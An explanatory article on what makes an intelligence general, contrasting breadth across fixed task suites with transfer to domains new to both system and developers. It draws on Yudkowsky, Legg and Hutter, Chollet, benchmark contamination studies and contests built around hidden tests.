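# General intelligence as breadth across known tasks or as transfer to unseen domains

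## What are the two ways to call an intelligence general?

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of problem. Psychologists study it in people, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hope to build it into machines as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Neither field has an agreed definition, partly because the word "general" has two meanings. Some people call a system general if it scores well on a long list of known problems, while others require it to succeed at kinds of problem that neither it nor its makers had met before. Two people can therefore agree on everything a machine did and still disagree about whether it is general.

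A *task* is a single type of problem with a way of scoring success, such as one video game or one kind of puzzle. A *domain* is a family of tasks that share rules, objects or knowledge, such as chess, cookery or organic chemistry. A *task suite* is a fixed list of tasks, known in advance, on which researchers score systems. *Breadth* is the sum or average of a system's performance over the domains of such a suite. *Transfer* is success in domains that neither the system nor its developers had encountered or designed for.

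### Intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization

A short definition from 2008 shows how easily breadth and transfer are conflated. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote much of the early work on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky began with optimization, by which he meant steering the future toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. *Optimization* (2008) uses the Toyota Corolla as an example. Almost none of the possible arrangements of a Corolla's atoms would make a car, and most of those that did run would suit a driver less well than the Corolla does, so its engineers had to find one of a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements.

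Optimization power measures how small the target is, in bits. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of all possible outcomes to those at least as good as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the target is one in four, or 2 bits. A one-in-a-million target is about 20 bits. Nobody can count the outcomes for a real car, and Yudkowsky offered the measure as an ideal to approximate.

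Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay from the following month, ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Efficient" means that the bits count for more when the optimizer uses fewer resources to get them. Natural selection is a powerful optimizer that works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. But it works by trial and error on living animals over millions of years, while a human engineer uses vastly less time and material. On this definition evolution is stupid, even though it produces good designs.

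The definition includes "cross-domain" because of machines like IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. When a reader asked about wealth and power, Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes the point with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

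The engineer surpasses the animals in two ways, which the example does not separate. She can build both a hive and a dam, while each animal can build only one, and she has also built something that neither animal can build. Suppose a workshop makes a robot with a hive program copied from bees and a dam program copied from beavers. The robot matches the engineer on hives and dams, so they tie on a count of those domains. If both are asked for a footbridge, the engineer can start sketching one, but the robot has no program for it.

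"Cross-domain" can mean success summed over listed domains or success in a domain that nobody listed. Yudkowsky's wording includes both meanings. He writes that humans can "operate across many different domains", which is breadth, "and learn new fields", which is transfer. He also summarizes improved intelligence as optimization that works across a wider range of domains, and a range can widen in either way. He did not separate the two because his 2013 paper was about whether machines could improve themselves explosively, and he thought a rough pointer to whatever lets brains play chess, price bonds and invent guns was enough to pose that question. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", which can also be read both ways. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) treated that phrase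 as another name for optimization power.

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 definition pointed out that his formula had terms for "efficient" and "optimizer" but none for "cross-domain". The reader suggested how crossing domains might work: an agent finds a method that succeeds in domain A, then constructs a mapping from A to another domain B and uses it to transfer the method. The honeycomb dam fits this sketch well, since the engineer takes a structure from the hive and finds where it belongs in the dam. The reader proposed measuring this power by the greatest distance between two domains that the agent can still map onto each other, but wondered whether the complexity of the mapping, the number of mappings or the speed of finding them would be a better measure.

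This is a proposal about transfer, since an agent that only stores a hive program and a dam program has no mapping between them. Other researchers have proposed ideas similar to its first half. Doumas, Puebla and colleagues explain human generalization across domains as analogy, in which people represent the relations among things in one domain and line them up with relations in another. Klenk and Forbus, in *Persistent Mappings in Cross-Domain Analogical Learning of Physics Domains*, built a program that learns areas of physics such as rotational mechanics and electricity through analogies with other domains, adding to the mappings as it gains experience.

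The distance between domains is harder to measure. Working with geographic data, Rolf and Alvarez-Melis found that certain distances between regions, computed from a model's numerical representations of images and locations, can serve as a proxy for how well a model trained in one region will perform in another. But this is a narrow case, because the task, such as forecasting crop yields, stays the same and only the region changes. Measuring the distance between domains as different as chess and cookery would be much harder. It is easier to leave distance out, choose domains the system has never encountered, and average its scores.

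### Two formulas

Write $s_M(d)$ for the score of a system $M$ in a domain $d$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $S$ for the set of domains in a fixed suite. Breadth is then the plain average:

$$\text{Breadth}(M) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{d \in S} s_M(d)$$

For transfer, let $K$ contain every domain that $M$ or its developers have encountered or designed for. Let $Q$ be a probability distribution over domains outside $K$, and let $n$ be the amount of experience that $M$ gets in a new domain before the scoring starts, in hours, games or worked examples. Transfer is the expected score:

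$$\text{Transfer}_n(M) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim Q}\big[\,s_M(d \mid n)\,\big], \qquad d \notin K$$

The breadth formula is easier to use because its inputs exist before the test begins and anyone can repeat the calculation. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) counts this as the strength of defining general intelligence by a list of tasks, and counts the list's lack of a natural end as the weakness. Breadth is also in current use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that grades AI agents by the number and diversity of the tasks they master, from a related set such as board games to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

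In the transfer formula, $K$ includes the domains the developers have met as well as those the system has met, because a developer who knows a domain can write a solution into the system by hand. A good score would then reflect the developer's skill as much as the machine's. For this reason, the AI researcher François Chollet included a separate grade for situations new to both the system and its developers when he graded degrees of generalization in 2019. $K$ also differs between systems, so a fair comparison of two systems has to use domains that are in neither system's $K$.

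The number $n$ matters just as much. A person will usually lose the first round of an unfamiliar board game and may win the tenth, while a machine might need ten million rounds to reach the same level, so a transfer score means very little without the amount of experience behind it. When $n$ is zero, the formula measures only how useful a system's existing knowledge is in an unfamiliar domain, while as $n$ rises, it measures learning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point in favour of definitions based on learning or adapting, which have an obvious measure in the speed of adaptation to new tasks.

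Someone has to choose $Q$, and the choice matters because a system may transfer well to unfamiliar card games and badly to unfamiliar sciences. $Q$ also cannot be spread evenly over every logically possible world, since theorems show that no learner does well in all of them. Transfer therefore still depends on scope, meaning the range of tasks relative to which a system counts as general, but the system cannot practice those tasks in advance.

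Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, published two formulas close to these. They use "stability" for an aggregate score on a fixed subset of tasks and "generality" for expected performance over a whole distribution of tasks. They illustrate the difference with engineers who each design a sports robot. An engineer who assumes the relevant sports are handball and badminton gets a robot that excels at those but fails at polo, while one who optimizes over all three gets a robot that can play them all.

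The second robot is better, but it has not shown transfer. Its engineer had polo in mind from the start, so polo belongs to $K$, and the robot's success there is breadth across three sports instead of its rival's two. The generality formula of Dhar and colleagues includes neither $K$ nor $n$. An expected score over a distribution is just an average over a longer suite unless the distribution extends beyond what the engineer has prepared for.

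### Two systems, ranked both ways

The two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders, as an example with invented numbers shows. System A scores 0.95 in each of 20 known domains and 0.05 in any new one. System B scores 0.60 in each of the same 20 and 0.50 in any new one. Both get the same amount of experience in a new domain before being scored, say ten hours. A is the more general system when measured by breadth across the 20 known domains, but B is more general when measured by transfer to new ones.

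If the suite grows to 40 domains by adding 20 that are new to both systems, A's average becomes (20 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.05) / 40 = 0.50, and B's becomes (20 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.50) / 40 = 0.55. B now leads on breadth, though neither system has changed. B takes the lead when the sixteenth new domain is added, bringing the suite to 36.

The reversal may not last. Once the suite of 40 is public, A's developers can prepare for the 20 added domains as they did for the original 20. If B's developers do the same, and each system performs as well in the added domains as in the original ones, breadth returns to 0.95 for A and 0.60 for B. Neither system's transfer to domains outside the 40 changes.

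| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth, 20 known domains | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Breadth, 40 domains, half of them new to both systems | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Breadth, the same 40 after both sets of developers prepare | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Transfer, domains outside the 40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Whoever chooses between a suite of 35 tasks and a suite of 36 therefore decides which system wins, and that is often a company with a system to promote. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this objection to claims that a system is AGI because it matches people across a set of tasks. Performance on a task set is only as general as the set, and the party making the claim picks the set and can enlarge or narrow it afterwards.

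If a buyer's work stays inside the 20 known domains, A is by far the better choice. If a share $p$ of the work falls in new domains, A's expected score is 0.95 − 0.90$p$ and B's is 0.60 − 0.10$p$, so A scores higher as long as $p$ is below 0.4375. When people disagree in practice about whether breadth or transfer matters more, they are often disagreeing about $p$ and about how bad failure would be.

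Legg and Hutter took the growth of the suite to its limit. Their formal measure, universal intelligence, is $\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V^{\pi}_{\mu}$, where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that an agent $\pi$ can expect in an environment $\mu$, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed bound. $K(\mu)$, which is unrelated to the set $K$ above, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so every extra bit halves an environment's weight and simple environments count most. The sum includes environments the agent has met and ones it has not, and Deep Blue, which earns next to nothing outside chess, gets a very low score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, notes that a specialized algorithm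 may beat even AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximizes universal intelligence, on a particular set of benchmarks, but that AIXI must pull ahead eventually as the set broadens, given the same training data. Nobody can compute the full sum, because it is infinite and no program can compute $K(\mu)$ in general, so any real test uses a finite sample. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test by generating random programs in a very simple programming language, using each one as an environment, and averaging the rewards that agents earned. The individual programs could be new to an agent, but the developers knew the language, and the choice of language biases the sample. With a language like Lisp, which handles lists compactly, environments built on lists would turn up more often, and Legg and Veness observe that a developer would then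 make the fastest progress by improving how the agent handles lists.

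## Why can a system master a fixed set of tasks without being general?

Legg and Veness imagine a developer who raises an agent's score by improving how it handles lists. This developer knows what the test contains, as does anyone who builds for a fixed set of tasks. Such developers can raise a system's average score in several ways without making it better at any task outside the set.

### Answers built in by hand

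The most direct way for a system to master a fixed set of tasks without being general is for its developers to solve each task themselves and write the solutions into the program. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy problems like those in intelligence tests. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, cites it as a case in which the developer solved the test and the program only contained the solution. On this view, the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof. Intelligence tests work on people because their designers assume that test-takers have not practised the tasks, an assumption they cannot make about a programmer.

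For a suite of twenty tasks, developers can write twenty programs and add a router that recognizes each task and passes it to the matching program. The robot with a hive program and a dam program was a small example of this design. AI researchers once took the design seriously as a theory of generality and called it the "big switch hypothesis". They reasoned that general methods are too weak for expert work, so a general problem-solver must be a set of specialized programs connected by a switch.

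Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg examined the idea in *On Generality and Problem Solving* using DENDRAL, their program for working out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. The spectrum records the fragments a molecule breaks into under an electron beam. DENDRAL had a switch that selected a specialist, a set of methods for one chemical family, such as ketones, ethers or amines. It guessed the family, ran that specialist, and tried another guess if the spectrum did not fit. The designers supplied the knowledge in each specialist. They estimated that on amines the specialized methods ran up to 30,000 times faster than the program's most general ones, and on some families DENDRAL rivalled the best human chemists.

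When DENDRAL had no specialist for a family of compounds, its switch defaulted to the slow general methods, and it performed "as a novice, or worse". This was the case for most of chemistry. It would still have scored as an expert chemist on a test suite made up of ketones, ethers and amines.

Feigenbaum and colleagues pointed out that people are also weak outside their specialities, and that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. But a chess master can learn algebra, while DENDRAL's designers mostly had to add new abilities to it themselves. The exception was an additional program that derived the rules for new specialists from a general theory of mass spectrometry, within one broad class of molecules. That program, more than the switch, gave DENDRAL some generality.

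### Bought skill

Chollet's argument covers learned solutions as well as hand-written ones. He argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by giving a system unlimited priors (knowledge or structure it has before it starts the task) or unlimited training data. He illustrates the second with a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored and repeats the action recorded there. A video game can supply unlimited practice data, so developers can fill the table until every situation in the game closely resembles a stored one. Each added entry improves the system's skill at the game, but the system gets no better at handling situations unlike those in the table.

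François Chollet's example of this is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet argues that skill at chess still counts as a sign of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing the game. A person who plays well must have learned to, using a general ability that could have gone into many other skills. Engineers gave Deep Blue its skill, so its play showed their intelligence. Chollet makes the same argument against the complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at something. He replies that chess was a good test for people because they use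 a general ability to learn it, and that this reason never applied to machines.

By this argument, a machine's high score is weak evidence for or against general intelligence, because a general system and one given enough task-specific data or programming would both get it. The same score is much stronger evidence of general intelligence in a person, who mostly can't get it through task-specific preparation alone. Chollet also claimed that the deep learning systems of 2019 were much like the lookup table, a separate claim that only tests on unfamiliar material can settle.

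### Tuning and leaked tests

Developers of language models rarely write solutions by hand, but a benchmark suite can still influence a model through its training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In "benchmaxxing", developers optimize for a benchmark without training on its test items, for instance by generating similar problems or tuning to its answer format. In "benchleaking", the test items get into the training data.

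One way to detect tuning to particular tasks is to change those tasks slightly. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks. According to the research group Epoch AI, its makers wrote them from scratch to limit contamination, meaning the presence of test items or close copies in training data. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that between the original and altered versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops measure tuning only roughly, since an altered task may be harder. Both models still solved most of the altered tasks, so tuning cannot explain all of their original scores.

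The evidence for leaks is more direct. The researchers gave four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions and answers from the same test, once copying the original's misspelling "examble". It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

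The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. ERNIE might have solved many of those items without having seen them, so its true average probably lies between the two figures.

The corrected average of 68.6 also hides some very low scores, including 3.7 on HumanEval, 14.2 on OpenBookQA and 17.2 on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems. A system that scores 1.00 in 18 domains and 0 in two has the same average as one that scores 0.90 in all 20. The two zeros are a reason to doubt that the first system would succeed in a twenty-first domain, because whatever produced its perfect scores did not carry over even to the rest of the list. Larger suites hide failures more easily, since one total failure lowers the average by five points out of 100 in a suite of 20 domains but by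 only one point in a suite of 100. Publishing the lowest score next to the average would reveal such failures.

Deleting copies of the test from the training data does not solve this either, because reworded versions remain. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose data are public, for items that reworded test problems. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems they checked from CodeForces. The filters that AI companies have described, and the standard alternatives, each removed at most 6.5% of these matches.

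They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the held-out half. When they mixed in the rewordings at the rate they had estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, held-out accuracy still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles did not change, though this is a weak comparison because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those before the training. Most of what the model learned was specific to MuSR, even though it improved on held-out puzzles, which are the usual safeguard against memorization.

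A test can be contaminated before anyone publishes it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private clinical genomics test with new questions based on published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall the answers to questions it has never seen.

### Rebuilding the test

Researchers can check how much a system's score depends on familiarity with a benchmark by building a new version of the test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that the field had used for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and assembled 10,000 new images. Every model was less accurate on the new tests, by 11 to 14 percentage points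 on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new ImageNet test than earlier ones, although they had come out of more rounds of tuning to the old test images. If a decade of that tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. Each additional point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new images had been matched to the old. Correcting for it left about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points unexplained.

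Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made a new version of GSM8k. Human writers, without help from any language model, wrote 1,205 new problems with a similar number of steps and similar-sized answers to the originals. When people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new set was not harder.

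The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Microsoft's Phi-2, a small model that had clearly overfitted, scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

These results give some reassurance about the old scores, but both teams wrote new items for a familiar task. They therefore measured what Chollet calls local generalization, the ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind. A router with one good arithmetic specialist would pass the new arithmetic test as easily as the old one.

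### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a test of practical programming with 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model passes a task if its change to the code satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, and AI companies came to report their scores on it with each major release. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

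One reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, a sixth of the benchmark. Some hidden tests, for example, required a function name that the task description never gave. Even an excellent programmer would mostly fail the flawed tasks, so a model with no prior exposure would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

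The other reason was contamination. OpenAI probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. It also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. On one, the model's reasoning drew on the project's release notes to work out a parameter missing from the description. The two faults compound each other, because memory helps most on tasks that nobody could solve from the description alone. Gains near the top of the scale increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

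OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

### The argument from compression

Defenders of breadth have a good reply to all this, which is that tricks take up room. Let $c_i$ be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that masters task $i$ on its own, and let $B$ be the size of the whole system. A router with a specialist for each of $n$ tasks needs roughly the sum of the $c_i$, plus a little for the switch. Now suppose that a system masters the suite although

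$$B \ll \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i .$$

It has no room for separate solutions, so some of its parts must serve several tasks at once.

Multiplication shows why a system's size matters. A table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers up to 9,999 has 100 million entries and takes up more than 300 megabytes, so if a program of a few hundred bytes gets every product right, we can tell without reading its code that it uses a rule. Similarly, a small system that handles a whole suite of tasks would have to rely on structure the tasks share. The parts that already serve many unlike tasks are the most likely to help with a task outside the suite. On this argument, great breadth in a small system is evidence of transfer.

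Zhang and colleagues offer some support, suggesting that the strongest models learn to reason well enough that having seen GSM8k makes little difference. Their evidence is that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. But this only partly fits the argument, because the largest model also had the most room to memorize answers.

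The argument holds when the tasks are many and varied, storage is limited, and nobody has tuned the system to each task. Storage is harder to limit than it seems. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on language models with at most 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Adding a single copy of a mathematics test to their training data raised their scores above what the paper's scaling laws predict for any amount of training on clean data. A test set is very small compared with everything else a model stores, so even a small model can store the answers.

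Tuning a system for each task undermines the argument in a different way, by storing task-specific information outside the system. If the developers write special instructions for a task or give the system a tool built for it, the bits in the instructions or tool count toward $B$ too. Otherwise, a switch that only routes each task to one of twenty remote specialists would appear to compress the tasks very well.

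Another difficulty is that nobody can compute the $c_i$. A working program gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, so a suite that seems to need a lot of space may turn out to need much less once someone finds shorter separate solutions. Even when a system has compressed the tasks, their similarity limits what we can conclude. If a small system masters twenty board games, it has probably found structure that board games share, which is a good reason to expect success at a twenty-first but hardly any reason to expect it at cooking.

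## How can success in domains never seen before be defined and measured?

The problems in the rebuilt arithmetic test were new to every model, but every developer knew what school arithmetic was and every model had trained on plenty of it. A problem can be new in a much stronger sense. It may be a new item in a familiar task, a new task in a familiar domain, or part of an entirely new domain. In each case, it may be new only to the system or also to its developers. The table gives examples for a chess program.

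| | New to the system only | New to its developers too |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A position the developers know but kept out of training | A position from a game played after they finished |
| Task | A chess variant they know but kept out of training | A variant that someone invents after they finish |
| Domain | Cookery, if the developers can cook | A field whose rules and objects nobody on the team has met |

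Transfer requires a domain that is new to both the system and its developers. The other five entries are weaker, but most published tests of generalization fall among them.

### Who has to be surprised, and by how much

Chollet calls success in situations that are new to the system "system-centric generalization". For an image classifier trained on labelled photographs, accuracy on other photographs measures this. But if an engineer studies the same photographs and writes the classification rules by hand, every photograph is new to the program, including those the engineer used to write the rules. A fair test needs photographs that the engineer has not studied either. Chollet calls success on those "developer-aware generalization", and notes that it amounts to treating the developer as part of the system.

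Chollet also grades generalization by how different the new situations are. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by searching every possible continuation shows none, because it faces no uncertainty. A classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs shows local generalization when it tells them apart in new photographs. Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a car that drives itself under any conditions and a robot that passes Wozniak's coffee test by entering a random kitchen and making a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet found it only in humans and possibly other intelligent species. Humans show it in both senses, because they adapt quickly to situations they have not met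 themselves and can also handle situations that none of their ancestors met during evolution, the closest human equivalent of a developer.

The coffee test is a weaker test of transfer than it looks, because developers know in advance that the job is making coffee and can train the robot in thousands of other kitchens. Passing shows that the robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it is little evidence that the robot could do a different job, such as changing a tyre.

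### Chollet's formula

These grades do not say how much credit a system deserves for a given success. Chollet's formula does, by relating the skill a system gains to the knowledge it started with and the practice it had. For a system $IS$ and a scope of tasks, it reads:

$$I_{IS,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur_T} P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

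- $T$ is a task in the scope, and Avg is the average over all such tasks.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on solving it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning a sequence of practice situations with the system's responses and the feedback on them. $Cur_T$ contains the curricula that bring the system up to $\theta_T$, and $P_C$ is the probability of each. A system that reaches the threshold only half the time therefore gets only part of the credit.
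- $GD_{IS,T,C}$ is the generalization difficulty, $P_{IS,T}$ the system's priors and $E_{IS,T,C}$ its experience.

Chollet defines the last three quantities in bits of information. Let $Sol$ be the shortest program that reaches $\theta_T$, let $H(Sol)$ be its length, and let $H(Sol \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $Sol$ when it has $x$ as input. Write $IS_0$ for the system before practice and $IS_t$ for the system at step $t$. Then:

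$$P_{IS,T} = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

$$E_{IS,T,C} = \frac{1}{H(Sol)}\sum_t \big[H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t)\big]$$

$$GD_{IS,T,C} = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system already contains. Experience adds up the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of practice. If a slow learner has to meet the same fact five times, all five count. $TrainSol$ is the shortest program that performs optimally on the practice situations, and generalization difficulty is the fraction of the solution that this program and the initial system together leave out. (Chollet's prose describes it as the fraction they explain, but his formula gives the remainder.)

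He illustrates the gap between practice and test with labelled points on a line. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right. When the simplest rule from practice also passes the test, the generalization difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's score.

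Here is an example with invented numbers. Two systems learn the same unfamiliar card game to the same standard, and the shortest program that plays it to that standard is 1,000 bits long. System A's makers built in knowledge of card games that supplies 600 of those bits. System B starts with 100. Each gets the rest from practice and wastes nothing, so A takes in 400 bits and B takes in 900. Suppose the simplest program that wins the practice hands would supply another 200 bits that neither system had at the start. That leaves 200 bits unexplained for A and 700 for B. Setting $\omega_T$, $\theta_T$ and $P_C$ to 1 gives:

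| | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.2 |
| System B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.7 |

B scores three and a half times as high as A, although it needed more than twice as much information from practice. A ranking based only on practice would put A first. In the formula, A's head start raises its priors and lowers the difficulty of what it had left to learn. B's score would fall to A's 0.2 only if B's experience rose to 3.4, nearly four times the amount it needed here.

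### What evaluators can measure instead

Nobody can compute the main terms of this formula. Priors, experience and generalization difficulty all depend on $H$, which is uncomputable in general, like the program lengths in Legg and Hutter's measure. Estimating $P_C$ would require training the system repeatedly on every task in a scope that may be infinite. An evaluator can do little more than choose $\theta_T$ and $\omega_T$ and estimate skill by repeated testing.

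Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, over the same scope and at the same level of skill, and calling the one that needs the least experience the most intelligent. This avoids the reversal between A and B but rules out comparing systems as different as those two. Hours or games then have to stand in for bits of experience. They are a crude substitute because a count of games includes practice that is irrelevant or repeats what the system has already absorbed, which Chollet's definition excludes. He proposes estimating generalization difficulty from the success rates of many people on each task.

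He also said a good test should use tasks new to both the system and its developers, list the prior knowledge it assumes, and require only about as much practice as a human would need. Developers should not be able to generate training data for it at will. Chollet objects to CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two games that test agents on unseen levels, because their level generators are public, so developers can create as many practice levels as they like.

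### Tests that entrants cannot see

The usual way to keep a task new to developers is to hide it. Contest organizers can keep a set of tasks private and run every entry on their own machines, as they can with the private part of Chollet's ARC puzzles. This does not work for a commercial model that runs only on its owner's servers, because the organizers have to send it the questions, and the owner could keep them. For such models, they can use a semi-private set, which they never publish but which outside companies may have received.

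The General Video Game AI contest, which began in 2014, went furthest in designing its test around hidden games. Most earlier game contests had asked programs to play a single game. In one, a simulated car race, entries got faster over the years by including more and more engineering specific to that game. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *General Video Game AI* that the organizers wanted to make such engineering impossible. Entrants practised on public games and could submit programs for preliminary ranking on a private validation set, where the games had anonymous names. After the deadline, the organizers ran the final entries on ten games that no entrant had seen.

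Agents in the contest's planning track did not have to learn these games from scratch, because each received a simulator that it could run forward to see where an action would lead. They had 40 milliseconds to choose each move. Even with hidden games, programs that switched among several sub-agents won five of the eight single-player contests from 2014 to 2018. These programs chose among methods of play and could not have held a ready solution for each test game, so their success is better evidence of generality than DENDRAL's performance on ketones.

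Agents in the learning track had no access to the simulator. In 2017 each agent had five minutes to practise on three levels of a new game before the organizers scored it on two others. In 2018 the organizers announced three games in advance, released two levels of each and allowed unlimited training. A sample agent based on DQN, a standard trial-and-error learning method, then scored 61.5 on a hidden level that closely resembled a practice level, and −1 and 0.3 on the other two hidden levels of the same game. Because the games were public, the 2018 edition mostly tested new items within known tasks, and even there the sample agent did well only when a level resembled one it had practised on.

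The Animal-AI Olympics of 2019 took its tasks from experiments on animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the setting, a small arena where a spherical agent rolls around looking for food behind walls, up ramps or inside transparent tubes. Psychologists who test a rat in a maze usually want to see how it behaves the first time, and treat practice in similar mazes as a flaw in the experiment. The organisers likewise kept their tests secret, but let entrants train their agents in any arrangement of the arena. Each entrant had to use the same trained agent for every test, whereas in many collections of games researchers retrain the same algorithm for each game and report the scores together.

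Entrants knew the names and brief descriptions of the ten categories of test, such as obstacles and numerosity. According to GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*, they could run their agents on 300 hidden problems during the contest, but saw only a score for each category. Even these scores leak some information, because an entrant can submit many versions and keep the best. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), the best agents did significantly worse than a human child in every category except food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) puts the contest's full set at 900 tasks, but the data on 59 children cover only 40 of them.

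Both contests tested new tasks in a known domain. Every hidden video game came from the same description language, and every hidden Animal-AI test used the same arena and the same kinds of object. Some shared structure is unavoidable, because a program has to know the format of its inputs and the actions it can take. But success in one such domain may not transfer even to similar ones. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) discussed an older contest in which programs receive the rules of unfamiliar games in a logical language. He observed that many programs that play well in it would be helpless at Atari video games, and vice versa.

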